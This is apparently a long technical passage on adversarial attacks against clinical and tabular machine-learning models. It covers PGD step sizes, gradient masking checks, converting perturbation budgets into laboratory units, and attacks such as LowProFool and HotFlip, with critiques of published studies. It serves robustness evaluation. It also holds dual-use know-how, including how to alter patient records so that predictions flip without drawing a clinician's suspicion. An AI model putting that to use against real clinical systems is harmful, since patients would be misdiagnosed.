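Steps can also be too long. In the interaction example, a second step of 0.3 leads from (−0.2, 0.1) back to (0.1, −0.2), and the attack then alternates forever between these two records, which both have a logit of −0.08.

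Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the attack. It begins with steps of 2ε to explore the permitted set and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that check and the step size did not change there. After halving, it resumes from the record with the highest loss so far. Each move also combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. Even without combining moves, reducing the step size fixes the attack that alternated between two records. Once the step size drops from 0.3 to 0.15, four more steps reach the best corner from either record.

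Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six fixed PGD settings on 32 of 43 image classifiers, but average robust accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than under the most effective fixed setting. Switching to the logit margin lowered it much more. A researcher with limited time would therefore gain more by trying a second loss than by refining the step size, though this is rarely true for a model with only two outcomes.

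### Random starts

Where the attack ends also depends on where it starts. In the interaction example, the corner (0.4, 0.1) is a local maximum. Its logit is only 0.16, but every small move within the budget lowers it. If the attack starts at a random permitted point and takes very small steps, it ends at the best corner about 65% of the time and at this one about 35%. Five independent random starts would all miss the best corner about once in 200 attempts.

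Mądry and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. Restarts still made some difference. Their robust digit classifier kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps from one start, 90.4% with 40 steps from 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps from 20 starts. A clinical model with a few strongly interacting features may not behave like an image classifier. In the two-feature example, the logit at the better corner is two and a half times that at the trap.

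### Why extra steps do nothing to a linear model

In a logistic regression the path never turns. The input gradient is (p − y)w, and no change to the record can alter the sign of p − y or the weights. K steps of ε/K therefore add up to

K · (ε/K) · sign(g) = ε · sign(g)

which is one FGSM step. For the patient in the earlier four-feature example, four steps of 0.05 lower the risk from 0.463 to 0.434, 0.406, 0.379 and finally 0.352, the same result as one FGSM step of 0.2. Larger steps reach the same record sooner, and the projection then holds it there.

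The 20-step attack in *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation* therefore produced the same records for its mortality model as FGSM would have, but with 20 times as many gradient computations.

The results of Niewzwaag and colleagues agree with the derivation. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on nearly 400,000 loans, and let the attacks change only features that an applicant could alter, such as income. For the logistic regression, the AUC fell from 0.904 to 0.862 under both FGSM and PGD. Accuracy, precision and recall were also the same under both attacks, as was the number of predicted defaults (16,118). Without projection, PGD's 40 steps of 0.01 could have moved a feature by 0.4, so the match also indicates that the projection to ε = 0.1 worked. Because the results are identical, the two attacks should be counted as a single test of the logistic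 regression.

The other models behaved almost as if they were linear. The neural network's AUC was 0.873 under FGSM and 0.872 under PGD, and the transformer's was 0.868 under both. In a preliminary test that let the attacks change any feature, PGD became stronger than FGSM as the budget grew. At ε = 0.02 the AUC was 0.86 under both attacks, but at ε = 0.2 it was 0.57 under FGSM and 0.36 under PGD. At ε = 0.4, PGD lowered the AUC to 0.07.

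An attack can push the AUC below 0.5, the value that random scores give. An attacker who knows the outcomes can lower the scores of patients who had the event and raise the scores of those who didn't, until the model ranks nearly all of them in the wrong order.

### A stronger attack that did less damage

By contrast, the attack with more steps and a larger budget did less harm in a clinical study, *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition* (Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 1,006 adults after treatment for COVID-19 in a Moscow hospital network. Its models used age, smoking and earlier diagnoses to predict who would have lasting symptoms about six months later. The researchers trained separate models for women and men, tested each on both sexes, and attacked the best-performing type, a graph neural network. FGSM had a budget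 of 0.1, while PGD had a budget of 0.3 and took 20 steps of 0.01.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original AUC | AUC under FGSM | AUC under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | 0.582 | 0.466 | 0.536 |
| Women | Men | 0.587 | 0.504 | 0.524 |
| Men | Men | 0.592 | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| Men | Women | 0.596 | 0.515 | 0.535 |
| Average | | 0.589 | 0.503 | 0.536 |

The paper calls FGSM the mild attack and PGD the strong one, but PGD's settings were weaker than the stated budget of ε = 0.3 suggests. Twenty steps of 0.01 from the original record can move a feature by at most 0.2, so αK/ε was only 0.67 and no feature could reach the limit.

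That does not explain the reversal, because 0.2 is still twice FGSM's budget. PGD could have reproduced FGSM's record by taking ten steps in FGSM's direction, with ten steps left over. In a model with two outcomes, a patient's loss rises only if the logit moves further in the wrong direction, so PGD's AUC could not have been higher if it had done at least as well as FGSM for every patient. If both attacks used the patients' true outcomes, PGD must have found a lower loss than FGSM for at least some patients. The higher AUC is therefore a failure of PGD's search, not evidence that the model resists larger perturbations.

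The published numbers are not enough to determine why the search failed. Its steps may have reversed direction, or it may have got stuck at a point like (0.4, 0.1), which a single long step could have passed over.

The graph model may also have given PGD misleading gradients. *Synolitic Graph Neural Networks of High-Dimensional Proteomic Data Enhance Early Detection* (Zaikin, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) describes this type of model, which builds a graph for each patient. Every feature is a node, and a small classifier trained on each pair of features sets the strength of the link between them. The network can also receive measures of each node's position, such as how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Shortest paths can switch abruptly when a link changes, and gradients don't capture such jumps. The gradient would also be wrong if the attack ignored how a change in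 the record alters the graph. With unreliable gradients, PGD's twenty small steps could partly cancel out, whereas FGSM takes only one step.

The reversal could also come from the labels. If the attacks used the model's own predictions as labels instead of the true outcomes, they pushed every misclassified patient towards the correct answer. The model trained on women misclassified about 41% of the women it was tested on. With so many errors, a more effective search would not necessarily produce a lower AUC.

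The size of the gap is also hard to interpret when the model is this close to chance. The original AUCs have reported spreads of 0.05 to 0.08, larger than the average difference of 0.033 between the two attacks. FGSM did more damage in all four comparisons, but these are not independent because they reuse the same two models and two groups of patients.

The paper compares its perturbations to "plausible laboratory measurement noise", but the model uses no laboratory results. Age is its only continuous input, and a change of 0.1 standard deviations is roughly a year and a half. The other inputs are yes-or-no entries such as diabetes or asthma. Changing one of these from 0 to 0.1 produces a value that doesn't correspond to having the disease or not having it, so the results reveal little about how measurement error would affect these predictions.

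### Gradient masking and checks for a weak attack

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though they exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found it in seven of nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference that year. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

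Three problems can make a model's gradients less useful to an attacker. First, gradients can be missing or wrong because the model contains a step without a useful slope. For example, if a clinical model groups age into decades, its gradient for age is zero even though a change from 59 to 60 can alter the prediction. The attacker can keep the real model for predictions and substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Second, gradients can vary at random because the model adds noise, in which case the attacker averages over many runs. Third, gradients can vanish or explode in very deep computations, which the attacker can sometimes avoid by searching over a different set of variables.

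Gradient masking can occur in a model that has no defence. Mahmood and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to recognise filled and empty bubbles on ballots. In one network, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles (500 filled and 500 empty), because the predicted probabilities had rounded to 0 or 1. A linear model had no such failures on the same images. The attack worked after the researchers switched to a two-class adaptation of Croce and Hein's loss, which is a version of the logit margin. Rounding probably does not explain the post-COVID result, because a zero gradient at the original record would have stopped FGSM too.

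Comparing attacks can expose such problems. The following checks come from Athalye and colleagues and from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019).

| Check | Result that suggests a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Compare FGSM with PGD at the same budget | FGSM succeeds more often |
| Increase the budget | The success rate stays level or falls |
| Remove the budget | Some predictions still do not flip |
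| Double the number of steps | The success rate keeps rising |
| Start from ten or more random points | The results improve markedly |
| Try random search or another method without gradients | It flips predictions that PGD could not |
| Transfer perturbations from a similar model | They work better than direct attacks |

The post-COVID results fail the first two checks at once, because PGD had both more steps and a larger budget. Removing the budget exposed the problem in the ballot classifiers, some of which still appeared robust to unlimited perturbations. An unlimited attack on a model of patient records should always be able to flip the prediction, because it could replace the whole record with that of a patient who received the opposite prediction.

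Some of these checks take much less computation on patient records than on images. The post-COVID study recorded about fourteen yes-or-no entries per patient. Fourteen such entries have only 16,384 combinations, so a computer could try all of them at many different ages without using gradients.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend scoring each case by the attack that worked best on it, instead of reporting a separate average for each attack. In the post-COVID study, that would mean keeping whichever of each patient's two altered records had the higher loss. If the attacks used true outcomes, the average AUC could then not exceed FGSM's 0.503, and the apparent advantage under PGD would disappear.

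A model can pass every check and still be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues say their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they expected the common mistakes to change. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues report that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the five signs from the 2018 paper as a conclusive test. They studied defences that add random noise to a network and argue that the five signs do not cover every case of masking.

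## What a perturbation budget means in clinical units

To interpret a perturbation budget ε clinically, the reader must know both the norm and how the developers scaled the features. Depending on the scaling, ε = 0.1 can allow a change in potassium that is smaller than ordinary laboratory error, or one large enough to be a medical emergency. The norm matters because only an ℓ∞ limit lets every feature change by the full amount at once.

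### Converting ε = 0.1 into original units

Multiplying a perturbation budget by a feature's standard deviation, if the feature was standardised, or by its range, if it was min–max scaled, converts the budget to clinical units. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the result is the most that the feature can change.

*ISeeU* (Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, 2019) reports the standard deviation and range of sodium, potassium and age in 22,413 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, but it did not use creatinine or lactate. For those two, the standard deviations below come from *Chain-of-Influence* (2025), which used MIMIC-IV, and *MIMIC-Extract* (2019), which used MIMIC-III. The ranges for creatinine and lactate are the limits that *Artificial Intelligence for early detection of circulatory shock in ICU patients* (2026) used to filter out implausible values, so they are wider than the range in most groups of patients.

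| Feature | Standard deviation | Range | ε = 0.1, standardised | ε = 0.1, min–max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 5.35 | 1.21–183 | 0.54 | 18.2 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 0.70 | 0.6–26.5 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.5 | 0.1–20 | 0.15 | 1.99 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.6 | 0–20 | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| Age (years) | 15.6 | 16–80 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

On the standardised scale, a potassium of 4.2 could rise to 4.27, a change no doctor would act on. On the min–max scale it could rise to 6.8, which can stop the heart. Sodium could also fall from 138 to 120 on that scale, and creatinine could rise from 1.0 to 3.0. The min–max change is 37 times the standardised one for potassium but only 4 times for age, so the choice of scaling also affects which features an attack can exploit most.

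### Outliers, skew and the choice of patients

The sodium and potassium ranges are so wide because of faulty entries. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez discarded unphysiological values, but their table still includes a sodium of 1.21 mmol/L, which nobody survives. A single reading can set the end of a range but barely changes the standard deviation. The potassium reading of 26.5, for example, is one of 176,528 and accounts for only about 0.002 of the standard deviation of 0.70.

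Age can cause a similar problem. To protect privacy, MIMIC-III shifts ages above 89 so these patients appear about 300 years old. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez set every age above 80 to 80. Without this cap, a budget of 0.1 on min–max scaled age would allow a change of 28 years.

The same budget converts to a much smaller change in cleaner data. *Machine learning can predict survival of patients with heart failure* describes 299 patients in Pakistan whose sodium ranged from 114 to 148 mmol/L, so a min–max budget of 0.1 would be 3.4 mmol/L, less than a fifth of the MIMIC-III figure. The conversion also depends on which values the filter accepts. *Identifying acute illness phenotypes via deep temporal interpolation and clustering network* (2023) accepted creatinine values up to 30 mg/dL. If the data filled that range, the same budget would allow a change of 3.0 mg/dL instead of 2.0.

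Standardisation is less sensitive to single errors, but it still depends on which patients are in the dataset and how the data are cleaned. *Chain-of-Influence* clips values at the 1st and 99th percentiles before standardising, which reduces the standard deviation and therefore the clinical size of ε. In *Unsupervised Learning to Subphenotype Delirium Patients from Electronic Health Records* (2021), creatinine has a standard deviation of 0.19 mg/dL, so a standardised budget of 0.1 would be 0.019 mg/dL, an eighth of the figure in the table.

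Skew creates another problem within a single dataset. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022) reports a median creatinine of 0.90 mg/dL in MIMIC-III, with 80% of values between 0.60 and 2.40. A few patients with failing kidneys have much higher values, which inflate the standard deviation. The budget allows the largest relative changes for the patients with the healthiest kidneys, since a change of 0.15 mg/dL is 25% of a reading of 0.60 but only 6% of a reading of 2.40.

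Taking logarithms before scaling reduces this imbalance. *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling* (2023) does this for creatinine, then scales the result so that the normal range, 0.5 to 1.3 mg/dL, runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, an increase of 0.1 corresponds to a rise of 0.08 mg/dL for a patient whose creatinine is 0.90 mg/dL, 0.15 for one at 2.40 and 0.66 for one at 14.

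### Measurement error and biological variation

Laboratory medicine measures how much a result can change without the patient's condition changing. Analytical variation is the spread of repeated measurements of one sample. Within-person biological variation is how much a stable person's true value fluctuates around its usual level. Laboratories usually express both as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Fraser (2020), in *Biological variation*, describes how laboratories use these figures to set limits on measurement error and to judge whether a patient's result has really changed.

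In *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood*, Sufrate-Vergara, Moreno-Parro and colleagues (2026) took weekly samples from 26 healthy people and 18 dialysis patients for 12 weeks and measured each sample twice. In the healthy group, within-person variation was 1.0% for sodium and 4.0% for potassium. Analytical variation was below 0.1% for sodium and 3.6% for potassium. For creatinine, *Routine serum creatinine measurements* uses a within-person figure of 6.0% and a minimum laboratory standard of 4.5% analytical variation. The table converts these percentages into original units.

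| Test and starting value | Analytical variation | Within-person variation | ε = 0.1, standardised | ε = 0.1, min–max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium, 142 mmol/L | under 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.54 | 18.2 |
| Potassium, 4.3 mmol/L | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Creatinine, 1.0 mg/dL | 0.045 (limit) | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.99 |

The standardised budget is less than half of potassium's analytical variation, but more than three times the limit for creatinine. For sodium, it is larger than the analyser's error but smaller than a healthy person's normal fluctuation. Calling ε = 0.1 "measurement error" would therefore be accurate only for potassium. The min–max budget is 13 to 33 times the within-person variation.

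For lactate, the standardised change of 0.26 is 13% of the MIMIC-III median of 2.0, so it would count as ordinary fluctuation only if lactate varied within a person by at least that much. Neither measure applies to age, because a recorded date of birth is either right or wrong.

A third yardstick is the reference change value, the smallest difference between two results that is unlikely to come from analytical and biological variation alone. At the usual 95% level it is

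RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

where CV_A is the analytical and CV_I the within-person variation. The factor √2 is there because both results vary. For the starting values in the table, this gives about 3.9 mmol/L for sodium, 0.64 mmol/L for potassium and 0.21 mg/dL for creatinine. All three standardised changes are below these values, so a doctor comparing the altered result with last week's would have no statistical reason to suspect a real change. The min–max changes are four to ten times too large to pass.

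Analytical variation suits a test of whether the prediction would hold if the same blood were measured again, and within-person variation suits a test of whether it would hold if blood were drawn on another day. The reference change value suits an attacker who wants to avoid attention. All three measures depend on the patients. Potassium's within-person variation was 6.8% in the dialysis group, and the patients differed so much from one another that Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues advise against using a group mean.

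### Can one ε serve every feature?

A single ε needs no clinical data and prevents researchers from choosing budgets that make their own model look better. But a standard deviation across patients mostly measures how much patients differ from one another, so it is a poor guide to how wrong one patient's result could be. Within-person variation alone ranges from 0.5% for sodium to 135% for adrenaline, according to *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules*.

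On the standardised scale, the reference change values are 0.74 for sodium, 0.92 for potassium and 0.14 for creatinine. A single ε that keeps creatinine within its limit can be at most 0.14, which is less than a fifth of the limit for sodium or potassium.

The choice of perturbation budget can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose two logistic regressions use only standardised sodium, potassium and creatinine. Model A has absolute weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, and model B has absolute weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.2. With ε = 0.1 for every feature, a sign step shifts A's logit by 0.12 and B's by 0.11, so A seems slightly more vulnerable. If each feature may instead move by its within-person variation (0.27, 0.25 and 0.04 standard deviations), the shifts are 0.18 for A and 0.24 for B. Model A depends most on creatinine, which the single ε allowed to move by more than its within-person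 variation.

Per-feature budgets are easy to add to a gradient attack. Write εᵢ for the largest change allowed in feature i. The ℓ∞ step becomes

δᵢ = εᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

and the projection cuts each change back to the range from −εᵢ to +εᵢ. A feature that the attacker cannot alter, such as age, gets a budget of zero. For ℓ2, the limit applies to the changes after dividing each by its own budget, so that √(Σ(δᵢ/εᵢ)²) ≤ 1. The best step is then

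δᵢ = εᵢ²gᵢ / √(Σⱼ εⱼ²gⱼ²)

The budget appears squared because a larger εᵢ makes a change in that feature both cheaper and, per unit of budget, more effective.

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) scale both the limit and the step size by each feature's range, with ε = 1/30. They call this "standardized-ℓ∞", which could mislead a reader who expects standard deviations. They tested the method on phishing, banking and income data. An ε of 1/30 would let sodium change by 6.1 mmol/L with the MIMIC-III ranges, but by only 1.1 mmol/L with the ranges in the heart failure data. The method adapts to each feature's units, but outliers can widen the range and so raise the limit.

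### Weighted norms and LowProFool

A weighted norm multiplies each change by a weight before measuring its size, so changes in some features count more than in others. Weights of 1/εᵢ give the per-feature budgets above. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) instead chose weights to represent what a human expert would check. In their example, a loan applicant who lies on the form does better to lie about something less important than income, which a bank employee will check closely.

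Their attack, LowProFool, minimises

L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

where r is the perturbation, t the prediction the attacker wants and v the list of weights. The symbol ⊙ means that each change is multiplied by its own weight. The first term falls as the model moves towards t. The second is the weighted size of the perturbation, and λ sets how much it counts. The attack works as follows:

1. Compute the absolute correlation of each feature with the outcome in the dataset, and rescale these numbers to serve as weights.
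2. Start with no perturbation.
3. Move a small distance down the gradient of the whole expression, without normalising it.
4. Clip every feature to the range observed in the data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then return the record with the smallest weighted perturbation among those that changed the prediction.

Ballet and colleagues used four credit datasets to compare it with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest unweighted ℓ2 change that flips a prediction.

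| Dataset | Success, LowProFool | Success, DeepFool | Weighted size, LowProFool | Weighted size, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% | 100% | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 86% | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 97% | 100% | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94% | 99.6% | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool's perturbations were 20% to 60% smaller than DeepFool's by the weighted measure, but their unweighted length was on average 1.7 times as large. Part of LowProFool's advantage may arise because the averages cover only successful attacks. LowProFool failed more often, probably on the applicants who needed the largest changes, and those applicants still count in DeepFool's average.

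Ballet and colleagues also compared each perturbation with the distance to the most similar real applicant, which is a useful comparison when a feature's measurement error is unknown. On the Australian data, the average weighted perturbation was almost four times that distance. Many altered records were therefore less like the original than another applicant's record was, so a small weighted norm does not guarantee a small change.

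FGSM succeeded on 59% of records in one dataset, 19% in another and none in the other two. Ballet and colleagues conclude that it does not work on tabular data, but they do not report the ε they used for it. FGSM's successful perturbations on the German data were 57 times as long as LowProFool's, so we can learn little from the comparison about a sign step of a sensible size.

Correlation with the outcome would be a risky proxy for how closely doctors check a feature. Low and high sodium are both dangerous, so sodium may have almost no linear correlation with death. LowProFool could then change sodium freely, as if nobody checked it. Weights based on reference change values would avoid this problem, but they would not account for doctors looking at some tests more carefully than others.

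### What kind of error each norm describes

An ℓ∞ budget corresponds to a slight error in every field, as if all of a laboratory's analysers were reading a little high or low. In a sign step, every error also points in the most harmful direction.

An ℓ2 budget can represent how unlikely a combination of errors is. Suppose 19 measurements have independent, normally distributed errors, each expressed in units of its own standard deviation. About 95% of random combinations then have a Euclidean length below 5.5. An ℓ∞ limit of 1.96 keeps each error within its own 95% range, but a sign step that moves all 19 features to the limit has a length of 8.5, which random error would almost never produce.

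The natural comparison for ℓ1 and ℓ0 budgets is a large error in a few fields, such as a misplaced decimal point, a mix-up of two samples, or creatinine entered in the wrong unit (1.0 mg/dL is 88 µmol/L). The sodium of 1.21 in MIMIC-III could be a reading of 121 with a misplaced decimal point. An ℓ1 budget of 3 standard deviations allows a change of 4.5 mg/dL in creatinine alone, or 0.16 standard deviations in each of 19 features. An ℓ0 budget limits only the number of altered fields, so their values need separate limits. Sun and colleagues' ℓ1 penalty on MIMIC-III records favours changes to only a few fields. Ben-Tov and colleagues limit the size of each change, then freeze the least useful features one by one to reduce the number of fields changed.

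### Two published budgets

Potter and colleagues standardise their features and illustrate ε = 0.1 with a patient whose weight goes from 70 to 72 kg. This implies a standard deviation of about 20 kg, which is realistic, since the delirium study reports 23 kg. They say the patient would stay in the "normal weight" category. That is true for someone 1.70 m tall, whose body mass index would rise from 24.2 to 24.9, just below the threshold of 25.

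But the illustration fits only the lowest settings. Nine of their eleven test budgets are larger than 0.1, and they train with budgets up to 0.5. At the highest test setting, ε = 1.0, the same patient could reach 90 kg and a BMI of 31, which is in the obese range. They also standardise yes-or-no columns, so for a diagnosis that 10% of patients have, ε = 1.0 can change a 0 to 0.3, which is not a valid entry.

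Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked a system that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. The data came from a US health survey, and the tests used 1,000 people whom the system had classified correctly. Liu scaled the features from −1 to 1 and used seven budgets from 0.1 to 2.0. Because this scale is two units long, ε = 2.0 under an ℓ∞ limit allows every feature to change to any value in its range.

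| ε | Share of the range | Age (18–85) | BMI (15–45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 3.4 years | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 10 years | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 17 years | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 34 years | 15 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 67 years | 30 |

Liu describes budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 as minor measurement errors or natural variation, but a ten-year error in a person's age is neither. Liu includes budgets of 1.5 and 2.0 as extreme cases, conceding that they could change an age of 20 to 60 and that a clinician would easily notice. An appendix meant to show that ε = 2.0 is medically plausible converts only budgets of 0.3 to 0.5 into clinical units. One of its examples is a 24 mmHg rise in blood pressure, but blood pressure is not one of the system's 50 features.

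The perturbation budget affects the main results. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, changed 64.7% of predictions on average, with a success rate of 36.5% at the lowest budget and 91.1% at the highest. The average includes budgets that allow almost any change to the input, so the 36.5% rate is the most relevant, and it is still high.

Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the size of the changes is unclear. If FGSM had moved all 50 features by ε, the perturbations would have had an average Euclidean length of 6.3 over the seven budgets. Liu reports 0.905, close to the average ε of 0.89. Clipping and repairs to implausible records would shorten the perturbations, or the software may have limited their Euclidean length instead of the largest change to any one feature. Liu also reports a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible examples, but this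 is the share of attack and budget combinations (41 of 42) that passed a check of physiological limits, not the share of altered records that were plausible.

### What a report should state

A reader can work out what ε means if a report gives:

- the norm, and whether the limit covers one measurement, one time point or the whole record;
- the scaling, with each feature's standard deviation or range and the cleaning rules that came before it;
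- the features that the attack could change;
- the largest allowed change in original units, next to the analytical or within-person variation where known;
- the sizes of the changes actually made, after clipping and repairs;
- the success rate at each budget, not only an average.

The entry for potassium in the MIMIC-III example could be as short as "ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 standard deviations, at most 0.07 mmol/L, about 40% of within-person variation in healthy adults".

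## How patient records differ from images and text

Gradient attacks on patient records come from image research, as does the assumption that a perturbation with a small enough norm changes nothing important. This assumption suits images because all pixels share the same brightness scale and an image remains valid when a pixel gets slightly brighter. Words have no such scale, and patient records combine laboratory values that can change slightly with categories that can only switch from one to another.

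The three kinds of input also differ in size. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attacked X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels. Teng and colleagues used clinical notes of up to 1,800 words. Sun and colleagues attacked patient records with 912 values, though many clinical models use far fewer.

| | Chest X-ray | Clinical note | Patient record |
|---|---|---|---|
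| Size | 50,176 pixels | Up to 1,800 words, each a list of 100 numbers | From about 8 values to several hundred |
| Units | One brightness scale | None | A different unit for almost every measurement |
| Values | Nearly continuous | Discrete | Continuous values, counts, yes-or-no entries and categories |
| Dependence | Neighbouring pixels resemble each other | Words depend on grammar and context | Physiology and arithmetic link the features |
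| Who could notice a change | A radiologist, if it is large enough to see | Almost any reader | A clinician who knows the usual values, or software that checks ranges |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) write in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* that a table has a fixed number of features, each with its own set of possible values, while texts vary in length. They also describe the features of most tables as relatively independent, so that software can change one at a time. Independence is a poor assumption for patient records, where, for example, creatinine and urea tend to rise together.

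### Images: the same lungs, a different answer

Gabriel and Yusuf trained a DenseNet, an image network in which each layer receives the output of all earlier ones, to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs. It classified 89.3% of 150 test X-rays correctly. A one-step gradient attack with ε = 0.021 cut accuracy to 62.0%. The network did worst on healthy patients, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 42%, mostly because it diagnosed them with pneumonia.

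Accuracy was 64.0% at ε = 0.043, 60.0% at 0.064 and 34.7% at 0.3, the last close to the one in three expected from guessing. The paper calls the decline monotonic, but the network classified three more images correctly at the second budget than at the first. With 150 images, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about eight percentage points, so this two-point rise is well within that margin.

Gabriel and Yusuf describe ε = 0.021 as 2.1% of the brightness range, or about five of 255 grey levels. They also standardised the images, and if the attack ran on the standardised values, the change was only about one grey level. They call the change imperceptible from visual inspection and report no test with radiologists. Still, the altered X-ray shows the same lungs, and a radiologist would almost certainly make the same diagnosis, so the drop in accuracy represents real errors.

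The audit does not support their further suggestion that scanner differences and image compression may already cause such failures in clinics. Those artefacts may be as large as the perturbation, but they do not follow the gradient, and the audit did not test whether random noise of the same size causes failures too.

One defence tested on altered X-rays depends on the structure of images. The network classified five slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each X-ray, and a vote among the five predictions raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.7%. A patient record has no mirror image, and shifting its columns would put the sodium value in the potassium field.

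### Text: a gradient step does not produce a word

A language model first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "stable" at (0.2, 0.9) and "unstable" at (0.8, 0.1). A normalised gradient step of length 0.1 from "stable" towards "unstable" ends at (0.26, 0.82). The model can compute a prediction from that point, but no word has that embedding, so nobody could type the altered note.

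Such steps can still be useful in training. The diagnosis-coding model of Teng and colleagues had an F1 score of 0.692 with embedding steps and 0.681 without them. F1 combines the share of assigned codes that were correct with the share of correct codes the model found. Teng and colleagues say the perturbations imitate doctors' different writing styles, but the perturbed embeddings correspond to no actual wording, and the comparison did not test notes by different doctors separately. The small gain in coding accuracy is therefore little evidence that the steps help with differences in writing style.

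Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, instead used the gradient to choose among real substitutions. Their classifier reads one character at a time and represents each as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 in that character's column. Replacing character a with character b changes a's column from 1 to 0 and b's column from 0 to 1. The linear approximation of the rise in the loss is therefore

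g_b − g_a

where g_a and g_b are the input gradient's entries for the two columns. One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible substitution at every position, and the attack picks the largest. To combine several substitutions, it keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and recomputes the gradient for each.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a news-topic classifier. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one report changed the prediction from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). On average, the attack needed to change about 4% of the characters. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% on the original texts to 85.7% on the altered ones.

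Swapping whole words is more likely to change what a text means. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. With these limits, one or two swaps caused a sentiment classifier to misclassify only 2% of the reviews it had originally classified correctly.

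They also compared the two approaches as training methods. HotFlip succeeded on 98% of texts against a model with ordinary training, 87% against one trained with embedding noise and 69% against one trained with real substitutions. The last model had an advantage because its training used the same kind of change as the test.

The same calculation works for categories in a patient record. Suppose a model stores admission type in three one-hot columns, and the gradient is −0.40 for emergency, −0.10 for urgent and +0.35 for elective. For a patient admitted as an emergency, switching to elective would raise the loss by an estimated 0.75, and switching to urgent by 0.30. A sign step with ε = 0.1 would instead set emergency to 0.9, urgent to −0.1 and elective to 0.1, which doesn't correspond to any admission type.

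Rounding a perturbed record's categorical values to the nearest valid category can undo the attack. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) found that FGSM and PGD never changed sex, race or marital status in 6,513 census records. With a budget of ε = 0.3, the original category's value could fall only from 1 to 0.7 and another's could rise only from 0 to 0.3, so the original still had the highest value. An attack can therefore leave a patient's fixed characteristics unchanged only because its budget is too small to change them.

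### What "imperceptible" means for a table

Researchers disagree about how easily people notice changes in a table. He, Ouyang and colleagues write in *TabAttackBench* (2025) that people can easily spot any change to a value. Ballet and colleagues argue that tables are harder to read than images because judging them takes expert knowledge. Neither group tested its view on people.

In a table of patient data, an "imperceptible" change can only mean one that does not arouse suspicion. Anyone who sees the original and altered records side by side will notice even a change in potassium from 4.20 to 4.27 mmol/L, but a doctor normally sees only the altered record. Whether the change arouses suspicion then depends on the reader's knowledge, the patient's earlier results and any automatic checks. For example, a potassium of 6.8 mmol/L would alarm a doctor but might mean nothing to a billing clerk.

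The 2024 study by He and colleagues proposes seven properties of an inconspicuous attack. Three require knowledge of the subject: whether the attack leaves fixed features alone, keeps values within a possible range and keeps related features consistent. The other four have formulas:

- **Proximity** is the norm of the perturbation.
- **Sparsity** is the number of features changed.
- **Sensitivity** divides each change by the feature's standard deviation, so a change counts for more in a feature that varies little.
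- **Deviation** is the Mahalanobis distance, √(δV⁻¹δᵀ), where V is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together.

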